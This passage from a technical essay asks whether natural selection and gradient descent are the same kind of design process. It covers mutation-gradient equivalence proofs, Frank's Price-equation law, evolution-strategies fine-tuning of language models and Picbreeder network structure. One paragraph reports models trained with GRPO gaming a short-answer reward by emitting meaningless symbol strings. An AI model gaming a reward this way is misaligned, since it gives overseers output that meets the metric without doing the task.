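Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, accept that gradient methods can learn without variation and selection at any level, whether connections, neurons or the whole network. But people designed those methods, and natural selection produced the brains that learn, so the researchers asked whether adaptation could arise in a physical system that neither design nor natural selection had shaped. They call the process they propose natural induction.

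Their model is a set of weights, in the ordinary sense of heavy objects, joined by springs. The springs pull and push against one another, so they can't all reach their natural lengths. When someone disturbs the objects, they move until no small movement would reduce the total energy:

energy = sum over all springs of ½k(r − l)²

Here k is the stiffness of a spring, r its current length and l its natural length. Many different arrangements are stable in this way, and some have much lower energy than others. The objects normally settle into whichever one is nearest.

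Real springs also give way a little. A spring that stays stretched for a long time slowly becomes longer, according to the rule

rate of change of l = (k/γ)(r − l)

where γ measures its resistance to this change. With a stiffness of 10 and a natural length of 10, a spring stretched to 12 stores 20 units of energy. If its natural length creeps up to 11, it stores only 5. The rule amounts to gradient descent on the energy, carried out by the metal with no computer and no loss that anyone chose.

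In a simulation, 15 objects settled within about 10 seconds and the springs changed over about 100. The researchers let the system rest in one arbitrary arrangement while the springs deformed. The springs formed a memory of that arrangement, and the system afterwards returned to it from more than 98% of random starting positions.

The more interesting simulation did more than remember an arbitrary arrangement. It had 300 objects, which repeated shocks scattered. After each shock, the system settled into a new arrangement and the springs changed slightly. Objects tend to settle into low-energy arrangements from a wider range of positions, so the system visited those arrangements more often and the springs adjusted to them more. The springs also came to reflect relationships between pairs of objects that good arrangements had in common, which led the system to better arrangements it had never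 visited.

Changing the springs changes the energy, so the researchers checked each new arrangement by restoring the original springs and letting the objects settle again. In 8 of 10 runs, the result was more than three standard deviations better than the average arrangement the original system reached.

They then separated the problem from the part that learns, using one set of springs that never changed to represent the problem and a weaker set that could give way. This worked about as well. In a third version, each object could take only one of two positions, and the springs encoded the task of dividing a network into two groups with as much connection as possible between them. No known method solves this task quickly in every case. Eight of the 10 runs ended more than four standard deviations from the average result of runs without learning.

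People chose the settings for these simulations, and the process doesn't always work. The shocks have to be frequent enough to move the system through many arrangements but rare enough to let it settle. The problem must also have a structure that relationships between pairs can capture. Still, the simulations contain no reproduction, no competing copies and no score for the system as a whole, so they are good evidence that adaptation doesn't require a population. Buckley and colleagues suggest that natural induction might occur in ecosystems or in the chemistry that preceded life, but they haven't shown that it does.

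They also set a higher standard for adaptation than Arthur does. In their view, a system has to get better at solving problems with experience. They consider reaching the nearest low point trivial, since a ball rolling downhill does the same. Plain gradient descent on the two-weight network would not meet this standard.

The springs may not pass a different test, from Allen and Bekoff, who count a trait as naturally designed only if it has a function. It is hard to say what function a low-energy arrangement of springs has, and nothing happens to the springs if they settle into a higher-energy one. With a trained network, at least the people who chose the loss function wanted a low loss.

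## Whether following a slope differs in kind from selecting variants

Neither gradient descent nor the coin-tossing procedure needs a population. The coin-tossing procedure tests its changes after making them, while gradient descent calculates them beforehand. Despite this apparent difference in kind, a network that changes only by random mutation follows, on average, the same path as one trained by gradient descent if the mutations are small enough.

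### Mutations that average out to gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a very simple kind of evolution. Their procedure works on one network and repeats three steps:

1. Add a random number to every weight. The numbers come from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so σ sets the size of the mutations.
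2. Measure ΔU, the change in the loss.
3. Keep the mutation if the loss has not risen. If it has risen, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise restore the old weights.

The number β sets how strict the test is. When β is zero, the procedure keeps every mutation, and as β grows, it rejects more of the harmful ones. Physicists use the same rule to simulate particles, with β as the inverse of temperature.

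For small mutations, the average change in each weight is

average change = −(βσ²/2) × gradient

which is the update rule of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

We can see where the formula comes from by looking at one weight whose gradient g is positive, so that raising the weight raises the loss. A mutation of size ε changes the loss by about gε. If the procedure kept every mutation, increases and decreases in the weight would cancel on average. But it keeps every decrease and rejects a small increase with a probability of about βgε. Each rejection removes an upward move of ε, so for increases of that size, rejection reduces the average upward movement by about βgε². The average of ε² is σ², and only half of the mutations are increases, so the weight falls by about βgσ²/2 per mutation on average. Mutations in the other weights also affect whether the network passes the test,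 but they are independent of this weight's mutation, so their influence cancels in the average.

At the start of the two-weight example, the gradients were −0.5 and −0.25. With σ = 0.01 and β = 20, the equivalent learning rate is 20 × 0.01² / 2 = 0.001, so the formula predicts that an average mutation raises the first weight by 0.0005 and the second by 0.00025. The first weight gains twice as much, as it did with backpropagation, even though each test gives a single score for the whole network. Averaging over many tests thus solves the credit assignment problem, which one test can't do. After 100 mutations, the average progress equals one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. But by then chance has also moved each weight up or down by about 0.1, which is more than the average progress, so the pattern would show up only over many runs.

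Whitelam and colleagues checked the proof with simulations. They trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave, rejecting every mutation that raised the loss. Single runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. By the end, each run had gone through ten million mutations, compared with a million steps of gradient descent. A network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights gave the same result. In a third test, with β at 1,000, noise made single runs look nothing like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs still roughly matched it.

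The match depends on small mutations. With larger ones, the networks still learned but took a different path, and with very large ones they stopped learning.

### The price of a random step

An average can hide a great deal of waste. It is easiest to calculate how much when β is infinite, so that the procedure rejects every harmful mutation. Whitelam and colleagues show that the average progress per mutation, measured straight down the slope, is then

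σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

A mutation moves the network by about 0.8σ on average along the line of the slope. Half of the mutations go uphill and the procedure discards them, so the network moves downhill by about 0.4σ per attempt on average, however steep the slope is.

The mutation also moves the network in every direction at right angles to the slope. With N weights, its total length is about σ√N, so the useful share is 0.4/√N. In a network with a million weights, only 0.04% of the mutation's length is useful.

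Useful movements add up over many mutations, while sideways ones partly cancel. If the slope stayed the same, total progress would catch up with the net sideways movement after about πN mutations.

| Weights | Useful share of one mutation | Mutations until progress matches random movement |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.2% | about 280 |
| 7,489 | 0.46% | about 24,000 |
| 1 million | 0.04% | about 3 million |
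| 7 billion | 0.0005% | about 22 billion |

Ten million mutations are far more than 280, which helps explain why even single runs of the 90-weight network stayed near the path of gradient descent.

A backward pass gives all N derivatives with about as much computation as two runs of the network. With a million weights, matching the progress of one gradient step would take about 2,500 mutations of the same length as that step, and each would need its own run to test it. This estimate favours mutation because it assumes the loss is a straight slope over the whole length of the mutation. If the loss curves upwards in most sideways directions, a mutation that long will usually increase the loss, so the procedure has to use much shorter ones.

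Testing mutations also requires less than following a slope, because it needs only a score and no derivatives, and a score is all that survival and reproduction could supply.

Selection may also be able to produce something that follows slopes. In *Gradient Descent Emerges via Natural Selection*, Shen (2025) evolved formulas by mutation and selection to replace the gradients used in network training. The surviving formulas closely approximated gradient calculations. Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors had suggested that the slow evolution of genes gave brains a way to approximate gradients. Shen's experiment makes that more plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

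### Sourbut's argument

Whitelam and colleagues' procedure has one network and one particular test, which is a long way from animals and plants. Oly Sourbut offered a more general argument about natural selection itself. It makes these assumptions:

- Each genome has a fixed fitness, which changes smoothly as the genome changes.
- A genome is a list of continuous numbers, always of the same length.
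- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- There is one parent at a time, and no mixing of genes.

The parent leaves an exact copy and a mutant, and one of them becomes the next parent. The choice is partly random, but a larger fitness advantage never makes either one less likely to be chosen. The formula for the choice can be any that meets this condition.

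When mutations are tiny, only the slope of fitness matters. Any mutation and its mirror image across the line of steepest ascent are equally likely and change fitness equally, so their sideways parts cancel in the average. A mutation and its exact opposite are also equally likely, but the uphill one is selected more often. The average selected mutation therefore points straight up the slope.

The coin-tossing procedure shows why the mutations have to be equally likely in every direction. It can move the two weights only diagonally, and it keeps the two mutants in which the first weight rises. The second weight rises by 0.05 in one of these and falls by 0.05 in the other. Averaged over all four outcomes, the first weight gains 0.025 and the second gains nothing, whereas following the gradient would raise the second by half as much as the first.

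Sourbut also sketched a version for large populations in which organisms exchange genes. Each mutation eventually spreads to the whole population or disappears, and its chance of spreading replaces the chance of winning a contest. This version assumes that genes eventually mix throughout the population, so it rules out the formation of new species. It also assumes that mutations spreading at the same time don't change one another's effects.

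Sourbut acknowledged that none of the assumptions is wholly true of nature. Fixed fitness is perhaps the least realistic. In Fisher's argument about sex ratios, for example, producing daughters is an advantage only while females are scarce, so as selection makes females more common, the fitness slope favoring daughters gradually disappears.

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic present another equivalence that holds in a limit, this time between evolutionary algorithms and stochastic gradient descent.

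### Nostalgebraist's objections

A critic writing as nostalgebraist replied that "equivalent" should mean exactly the same under the right conditions, and that Sourbut had not shown this.

One objection is that the noise in stochastic gradient descent differs from random mutation. The noise comes from the choice of examples, and one example can push several weights together. When the two-weight network had conflicting targets, every batch of one example moved both weights up or both down. In Sourbut's model, a mutant with one weight up and the other down would be just as likely. The difference may affect what networks learn, since Kucharavy and colleagues credit batch noise with helping training find weights that work for the whole dataset.

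Another objection is that gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that doesn't depend on the slope. In Sourbut's model, the relation between slope and step length depends on how selection works, and nostalgebraist asked when, if ever, the learning rate would be constant. Whitelam and colleagues had already given one answer, which is that the rate is constant at βσ²/2 when β is finite and mutations are small enough. When β is infinite, the average step is as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one, so the rate isn't constant.

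Nostalgebraist's most interesting point is that Sourbut's result was inevitable. Everything in the model is symmetrical except fitness, and the effect of a vanishingly small mutation depends only on the slope of fitness, so the gradient is the only direction that could appear in the answer. By that standard, almost every method that doesn't calculate curvature would count as equivalent to gradient descent, including methods people invented because they behave differently. At realistic sizes, the effect of a mutation also depends on curvature, which a plain gradient step doesn't use. That is how the coin-tossing procedure could escape from two zero weights when gradient descent could not.

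Nostalgebraist also expected that a population spread over a network's loss landscape would soon split into separate groups, and would then be more like many training runs than a single run.

Sourbut answered that the claim was only that selection takes noisy steps along the gradient, and doubted that the finer differences mattered for the conclusions people usually want to draw. Nostalgebraist replied that whether they matter depends on the conclusion. *Genes did misalignment first* goes further than Sourbut's claim, describing Sourbut's conditions as ones under which the same inputs lead to the same outputs.

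Nostalgebraist is right that "equivalence" is too strong, but the argument from symmetry also supports part of Sourbut's case. If a gradient direction appears whenever a test favours improvements among undirected changes, then blind variation is enough to make a process climb, on average, straight up a slope. The shared direction is then also weak evidence that selection and gradient descent are similar in any deeper way.

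### Frank's law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, unites many more processes. Frank writes natural selection, gradient descent, Bayesian updating (the revision of probabilities in the light of evidence) and most other learning methods in one form:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a list of traits or weights, and Δθ is the change in it. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each trait. The metric M is a table of numbers that determines how far a given slope moves each trait. The bias b covers changes from other sources, such as momentum, and ξ is noise.

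Frank starts from the selection term of the Price equation, which is the covariance of a trait with fitness. This covariance equals Mf, where M is the variance of the trait and f is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of fitness against the trait. With several traits, M contains all their variances and covariances. The Price equation's other term becomes b. In gradient descent, M is the learning rate, which is the same for every weight, and in Newton's method it is the inverse of the curvature.

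Suppose the two-weight networks could reproduce, with fitness rising by 0.5 for each unit of w1 and by 0.25 for each unit of w2. These are the gradients from the worked example with their signs reversed.

| Process | Change in w1 | Change in w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 |
| Selection, variance 0.1 in w1 and none in w2 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0 × 0.25 = 0 |
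| Selection, variance 0.1 in both, covariance −0.08 | 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.08 × 0.5 = −0.015 |

A higher w2 would be equally useful in all three cases. But if every network has the same w2, selection can't change it until mutation produces variation, while gradient descent changes it immediately. In the last row, networks with a high w1 tend to have a low w2, so selection for a high w1 lowers w2, much as selection for short beaks gave pigeons small feet.

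Strong selection also uses up the variation it depends on, because the best variants replace the others. Frank explains that evolutionary algorithms can be designed to avoid this by keeping enough variance to continue searching. People choose M for an algorithm, whereas in an animal population it arises naturally.

Frank states that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis" but a mathematical structure, and that at first it only divides change into parts. No experiment could refute it, so finding that selection and gradient descent both fit it isn't a discovery about either of them and doesn't show that they are the same kind of process. The law also covers Newton's method and Bayesian updating, which engineers use on purpose, so we can't use it to tell whether a process is a blind designer or an engineer.

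The law also has to be extended to cover a single network, which has no variance and therefore a selection term of zero. Frank does this by letting the population shrink towards a single point and replacing the vanishing variance with a number set by the algorithm. The mathematics is legitimate and useful for comparing and inventing algorithms, but M then measures real differences between organisms in one case and is a programmer's choice in the other. The row with zeros in the table shows that this difference has consequences.

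### Fine-tuning language models with random noise

Although random changes waste so much movement, they can still work on a language model with billions of weights, which most researchers for years assumed was hopeless. Earlier work with evolution strategies, a family of methods that test many randomly changed copies of a network, had used 10,000 copies or more for networks with a few million weights at most. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used 30 copies and adjusted every weight of models with up to 8 billion.

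Each round begins with one parent model. The program makes 30 copies and adds different random noise to all the weights of each. The copies attempt a set of tasks and receive rewards. The program converts these into scores with an average of zero, so the copies that did better than average have positive scores and the others have negative ones. It then discards all the copies and moves the parent:

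new weights = old weights + α × average of (score × noise)

where α sets the length of the step. The parent moves towards the noise in the better copies and away from the noise in the worse ones. There is no backward pass, which saves a lot of memory. The program doesn't even store the noise, because it can regenerate it from the random seeds.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with PPO and GRPO, two kinds of reinforcement learning that use backpropagation. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by five of the seven models.

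| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, 30 attempts per puzzle | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The comparison seems fair, since the researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used one set of settings for their own method. But Countdown may suit evolution strategies unusually well. In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much closer result on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Averaged over five models, evolution strategies scored 72.07% and GRPO 73.26%. A version of evolution strategies that accounted for each problem's difficulty scored 73.53%.

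The methods also differed in how they got their rewards. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the training included a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies never did this, even without a penalty. The researchers suggest that this is because evolution strategies improve the average reward of many nearby models. A trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights would raise that average very little, because most of the nearby models would fail at it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

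In the same experiment, the models trained with evolution strategies behaved more like the original model than those trained with GRPO did at similar rewards. Qiu and colleagues took this as a sign that the models trained with evolution strategies had kept their earlier abilities. That may not hold generally, since *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a loss of earlier abilities.

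Evolution strategies need only a score, so they can also train behaviour that is hard to express as a loss. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to make a model's answer to a question agree with what it says, in a separate conversation, about whether it knows the answer. Ordinary backpropagation treats the two conversations as unrelated inputs and gives no gradient for the relation between them.

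### How 30 copies can be enough

*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the method as approximating a gradient with random changes to the weights. With 30 random directions in a space of billions of dimensions, the approximation must be extremely poor. The method might instead work in a more Darwinian way, by finding a few good copies and moving towards them.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that evolution strategies don't need good copies. They trained 7-billion-weight models on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, and a much smaller network on handwritten digits. After the early stages, almost every copy did worse than its parent, but the parent kept improving.

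As a simplified example, suppose the parent scores 100, and moving a certain distance in any direction lowers the score by 10 points because the model is already well adjusted. The slope also adds a point in one direction and subtracts a point in the opposite direction, so two copies moved that distance in opposite directions score 91 and 89. Both are worse than the parent, but the difference between them shows which direction is better. With a shorter step, the loss shrinks with the square of the distance, while the gain shrinks only in proportion to it. A step a twentieth as long towards the better copy therefore loses 0.025 points and gains 0.05, for a score of 100.025.

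In a space with billions of dimensions, random changes of this kind all have almost exactly the same length, so they lower the scores by a similar amount and the scores remain comparable. Smaller changes produced some copies that scored higher than the parent, but training went more slowly because small-scale bumps in the reward hid the slope.

Dailey and colleagues also tried selection in the usual sense, by taking the best of the 30 copies and moving the parent a short way towards it. The parent improved, but less than it did with the weighted average. Averaging keeps the useful part of the movement at α, while the random part shrinks with the square root of the number of copies:

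random part ≈ α × √(number of weights / number of copies)

With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the random part of a step is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. The useful share is about 0.007%, compared with 0.0005% for the mutation procedure at the same size. Averaging improves the share about fourteenfold, but nearly all of the movement is still irrelevant, as the million-weight calculation suggested. Surprisingly, this irrelevant movement does the model little harm once averaging has shortened the random part enough. In the Sudoku experiment, using more than about 30 copies brought little further gain per round.

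These language models had learned from huge amounts of text by gradient descent before the experiments began. The results show that random changes can adjust a capable model, but not that they could have produced one from random weights with a practical amount of computation.

Evolution strategies also have features of both selection and calculation. The program adds noise to copies of the parameters without regard to which changes would help, and it updates the parameters only after testing the copies. The average of score times noise is a covariance, the same quantity that measures selection in the Price equation. But no copy survives or leaves descendants. The program uses the copies as measurements to calculate a change that none of them had.

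### What an average can show about design

Whitelam and colleagues' result shows that blind mutations can, on average, move a network down the slope of its loss just as gradient descent does. The loss sets the direction in both cases, so the movement may look guided even when a program only rejects harmful changes and never calculates the slope. People who think gradient descent resembles an engineer therefore need to base their case on how it makes each change, not on the path it takes.

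The difference is real at that level. The gradient for each weight exists in the computer before the weight moves, so gradient descent works by instruction. Nothing in a single run of the mutation procedure ever contains the average direction, and Whitelam and colleagues had to add up the results of a thousand runs to see it. A lineage of animals happens only once. Biologists can infer the slope it climbed, but no part of the lineage ever contained a record of it.

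If design requires a mind that comprehends what it is making, the equivalence doesn't affect whether either process counts as design. On Dennett's account, which doesn't require such a mind, the two processes can do the same design work, though they may need very different amounts of resources.

The equivalence is the biggest problem for people who say that natural selection designs things and gradient descent doesn't. They have to explain what selection contributes to design beyond the average movement up a slope. They could point to processes that the proofs leave out, such as species splitting, genes mixing, and rivals changing one another's fitness. These explain a great deal about life, but Darwin's account of the eye needs only small inherited improvements that accumulate.

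## Whether finished networks show what kind of process made them

Blind mutation and gradient descent can follow the same average path, but they might still leave different marks on the networks they produce. An archaeologist can tell that a pot was made on a wheel from the ridges in the clay. If networks carry similar marks, we could learn what kind of process made one by looking inside it.

### Tinkerers and engineers

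In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the biologist François Jacob argued that natural selection works like a tinkerer, who has no definite plan and uses whatever is lying around, such as an old bicycle wheel to make a roulette wheel. An engineer, by contrast, foresees the product, has materials and tools made for the job, and at best gets close to the limits of current technology.

Jacob called organisms "a patchwork of odd sets pieced together when and where opportunities arose". One of his examples is the lung. Some fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. A larger surface absorbed more, so pouches formed there, grew, and eventually became lungs. Tinkerers also tend to solve the same problem in different ways. An octopus's eye works almost exactly like ours, but its light-sensitive cells point towards the light, while ours point away from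 it.

His contrast suggests that old parts patched together for new jobs would be evidence that a blind process made a network, and separate parts that fit a plan would point to an engineer.

### A circuit that used its surroundings

A circuit produced by blind search fits the first half of this test very well. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip whose cells a computer can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells and no clock. This is hard because each cell reacts within about five billionths of a second, while a cycle of even the faster tone lasts about 20,000 times as long.

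A string of 1,800 bits specified the wiring. Thompson began with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string survived unchanged, and the program bred and mutated the others to make the next generation. The first generation's best circuit did not respond to its input. After about 4,100 generations, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. Earlier attempts had failed because they scored only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, so selection had no small improvements to build on.

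Thompson then held constant the outputs of as many cells as he could without harming performance. Only 32 cells mattered, and a few of these had no connected path to the output. Those few may have affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

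Engineers avoid such effects on purpose. Thompson explains that they divide a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels, because otherwise nobody could calculate what the whole would do. Evolution did not need these restrictions. Thompson was not surprised that the circuit lacked separate modules, because nothing in the way the bits encoded it favoured them, and he did not infer that evolution always produces tangled designs.

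### The same picture from two kinds of network

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison between evolution and gradient descent in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They used networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each network draws one picture by taking in the position of each pixel and giving out its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. The program then mutated the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue breeding from it.

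Kumar and colleagues chose pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rebuilt each picture's network as an ordinary layered network that does exactly the same computation. They then trained that layered network from new random weights, using gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture's 65,536 pixels. The trained networks drew pictures almost identical to the originals.

The networks look very different inside. We can display any neuron's response to all the pixels as a picture. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the two sides match only in the final output, after twelve layers of irregular patterns.

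The researchers also changed one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. One weight in the evolved skull network changes the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained copies usually distorted the picture or altered several things at once, such as the colours of the stem and the background.

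Kumar and colleagues call the trained copies' structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate pieces of the network handle what should be one concept, and entangled because concepts that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a "unified factored representation".

A small example shows how networks can agree on every pixel and still differ in this way. Let x be the horizontal position, with 0 in the middle, and suppose that a butterfly's wings should get brighter with distance from the middle. Two formulas do this:

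unified: brightness = w × |x|

fractured: brightness = a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x)

If all three weights are 1, the formulas give the same brightness everywhere. Both fit the picture perfectly, so both have a loss of 0. But raising w to 1.5 brightens both wings, while raising a to 1.5 brightens only the right one. The kind of structure gradient descent produces must therefore depend on something besides the loss, such as the network's architecture, its starting weights or the order in which it learns.

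A trained copy might still have order that isn't visible in single neurons and weights. Kumar and colleagues checked by extracting the main patterns that the neurons in each layer shared, but these looked only slightly more organised than the individual neurons. They also changed many weights together in random combinations. The evolved pictures still varied sensibly, while the trained ones still lost their structure. This evidence is visual and covers three pictures. The researchers selected the printed examples to try to show both kinds of network at their best, but published all the others too. The difference is too large to be an artefact of that selection, though its size can't be measured from pictures alone.

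Jacob's test gives the wrong answer here, because the network that arose by mutation and selection looks engineered and the one trained by gradient descent looks like a patchwork. Yet the evolved skull is a good example of tinkering. Symmetry appeared among its ancestors between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures built on it. Reusing old parts produces order if one of them is a good organising principle.

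### What else differed

The evolved and trained networks differed in much more than whether mutation or a gradient changed their weights.

People chose the Picbreeder images, so in that respect Picbreeder is closer to Sebright's pigeons than to natural selection. Many people like symmetry, and visitors may also have preferred pictures whose variants looked promising.

The visitors also had no fixed target, whereas each trained copy had one from its first step. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley tested whether this mattered by giving Picbreeder's kind of evolutionary algorithm finished Picbreeder images as targets, with nobody guiding the search. The resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that a fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm. The result shows that mutation and selection don't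 produce compact networks by themselves, though a larger network isn't necessarily a more disordered one.

The evolved networks also began small and gained parts gradually, while gradient descent had to organise a full-sized network from random weights. The evolved networks had fewer connections, too. When Kumar and colleagues tried gradient descent on the skull's original sparse wiring, all three runs got stuck without drawing the skull. The layered version had enough connections for gradient descent to succeed, but they also gave the network more ways to become tangled.

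Changing one weight at a time is also a problematic test because it closely resembles mutation. Picbreeder's visitors saw a network's mutants and chose among them, so a network whose mutants were all noise would have left few descendants. The evolved networks had therefore passed something like this test in every generation. Plain gradient descent never measures the loss of a disturbed copy of the network.

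Kumar and colleagues acknowledge many of these differences and say that gradient descent need not always produce fractured networks, but they suspect that language models are fractured too. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 got both right, but this doesn't show that it has one general method of counting, any more than drawing a perfect skull shows that a network represents symmetry.

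### Changing one difference at a time

Several later experiments vary these conditions separately. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the pictures. When the researchers changed single weights in one resulting skull network, the picture changed fairly smoothly and still mostly looked like a skull, but no single change neatly opened a mouth or closed an eye. So most of the smoothness doesn't require human visitors, although their choices may explain the neat separation of features in the original networks. The models had learned from human data, so the experiment doesn't remove human taste altogether.

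In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved pattern of connections in the layered network, gave the remaining weights new random values, and trained them by gradient descent. With suitable settings, many neurons developed symmetric patterns, though the network was less orderly than the original.

They also started from a dense network and pruned it by comparing the response patterns of neurons in the same layer, deleting one of any pair that was too similar, retraining the network, and repeating. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. To score the results, they disturbed each nonzero weight and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks cut to the same size by three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three pictures,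 while those cut by similarity pruning always scored above 0. It therefore matters which connections remain, as well as how many. The score is imperfect, because a weight that has no effect would also pass.

The strongest evidence that gradient descent isn't to blame comes from Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a study by a team that includes two of Kumar's co-authors. They trained networks on the butterfly again but changed the loss:

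total loss = picture error + λ × compression error

A second network supplies the compression error. In one version, it compresses each neuron's pattern of 65,536 values into two numbers and then reconstructs the pattern. It reconstructs regular patterns more accurately than irregular ones, so the main network can lower its total loss by making its patterns more regular. The number λ sets the weight of the compression error in that loss. The second network learns only from the values it already reconstructs best, since otherwise it might adapt to irregular patterns instead of discouraging them.

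The neurons in the successful networks were much more symmetric than those produced by ordinary training. The results varied with the random starting weights, and these networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. But the training involved no visitors, no growth, and no change of target. Gradient descent still did all the fitting, and changing the loss was enough to produce a different style of solution.

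Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on division modulo 97, where success is easier to measure. Here 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, one more than 97. With weight decay alone, a small transformer typically needed 98,000 steps to solve problems it had not trained on. Adding the fastest version of the compression penalty cut this to 8,000. Even a compressor with fixed random weights reduced the number of steps from 98,000 to 33,000 in one version, but another version stopped seven of the eight runs from succeeding in the time allowed. A simple bottleneck can therefore encourage general solutions, though a badly chosen one can hinder them.

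Orderly structure may have practical benefits. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares pairs of networks with identical outputs and reports that unified networks retain old skills better when they learn new ones.

### Fewer connections

We can make gradient descent produce readable circuits in language models too. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models whose training kept most of their weights at zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task on its own. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

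One task was to close a piece of text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model used one neuron to detect quotation marks and another to distinguish single from double ones, then copied the type to the end of the text. An engineer might well have designed this circuit, but gradient descent found it, under a limit on connections that people had chosen.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. However, this sparsity makes the models lose some of their ability to model language.

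Evolution responds to a similar pressure. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012) evolved simulated networks that took a few pixels as input and had to recognise patterns on the left and right. The networks did not divide into modules when selection rewarded only correct answers, but tended to form separate modules for the two sides when it also penalised connections. Real nerve fibres take material and energy to build and maintain, so animals face such a penalty without anyone imposing it.

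Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, extended the result to hierarchy, in which small modules combine into larger ones. Even when the task was hierarchical, networks evolved a hierarchy only with a connection cost. Networks evolved with the cost also performed better and adapted faster to new environments.

### Constraints or the optimizer

These studies fit into a table with the optimizer across the top and the conditions down the side.

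| | Mutation and selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Only success at the task counts | Thompson's circuit; networks evolved without a connection cost | The trained skull, butterfly and apple; ordinary language models |
| Something also favours simple structure | Networks evolved with a connection cost; Picbreeder | Weight-sparse transformers; the butterfly with a compression penalty |

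The networks and circuits in the top row are mostly tangled, and those in the bottom row are much more orderly, whichever optimizer produced them. The modular-addition network also belongs at the bottom right, since its tidy rotations depended on training that favoured small weights. Legible structure therefore seems to follow mainly from constraints and goals. How readable a network is gives poor evidence of whether an engineer-like process or a blind one made it.

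The table doesn't prove this, because its entries come from different tasks and use different measures of order. Picbreeder's place in it is also debatable, since it had no penalty on connections. Its pressure towards simple structure came from growth and from the visitors' choices.

The optimizer may still matter in two ways. First, gradient descent got stuck on the sparse wiring that evolution had produced, so some constraints may suit one optimizer and not the other. Second, selection among mutants favours networks that tolerate mutation, which is a constraint built into the optimizer. Thompson noted the same tendency in evolved circuits, and Qiu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the behaviour of language models trained with evolution strategies.

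### An experiment to separate them

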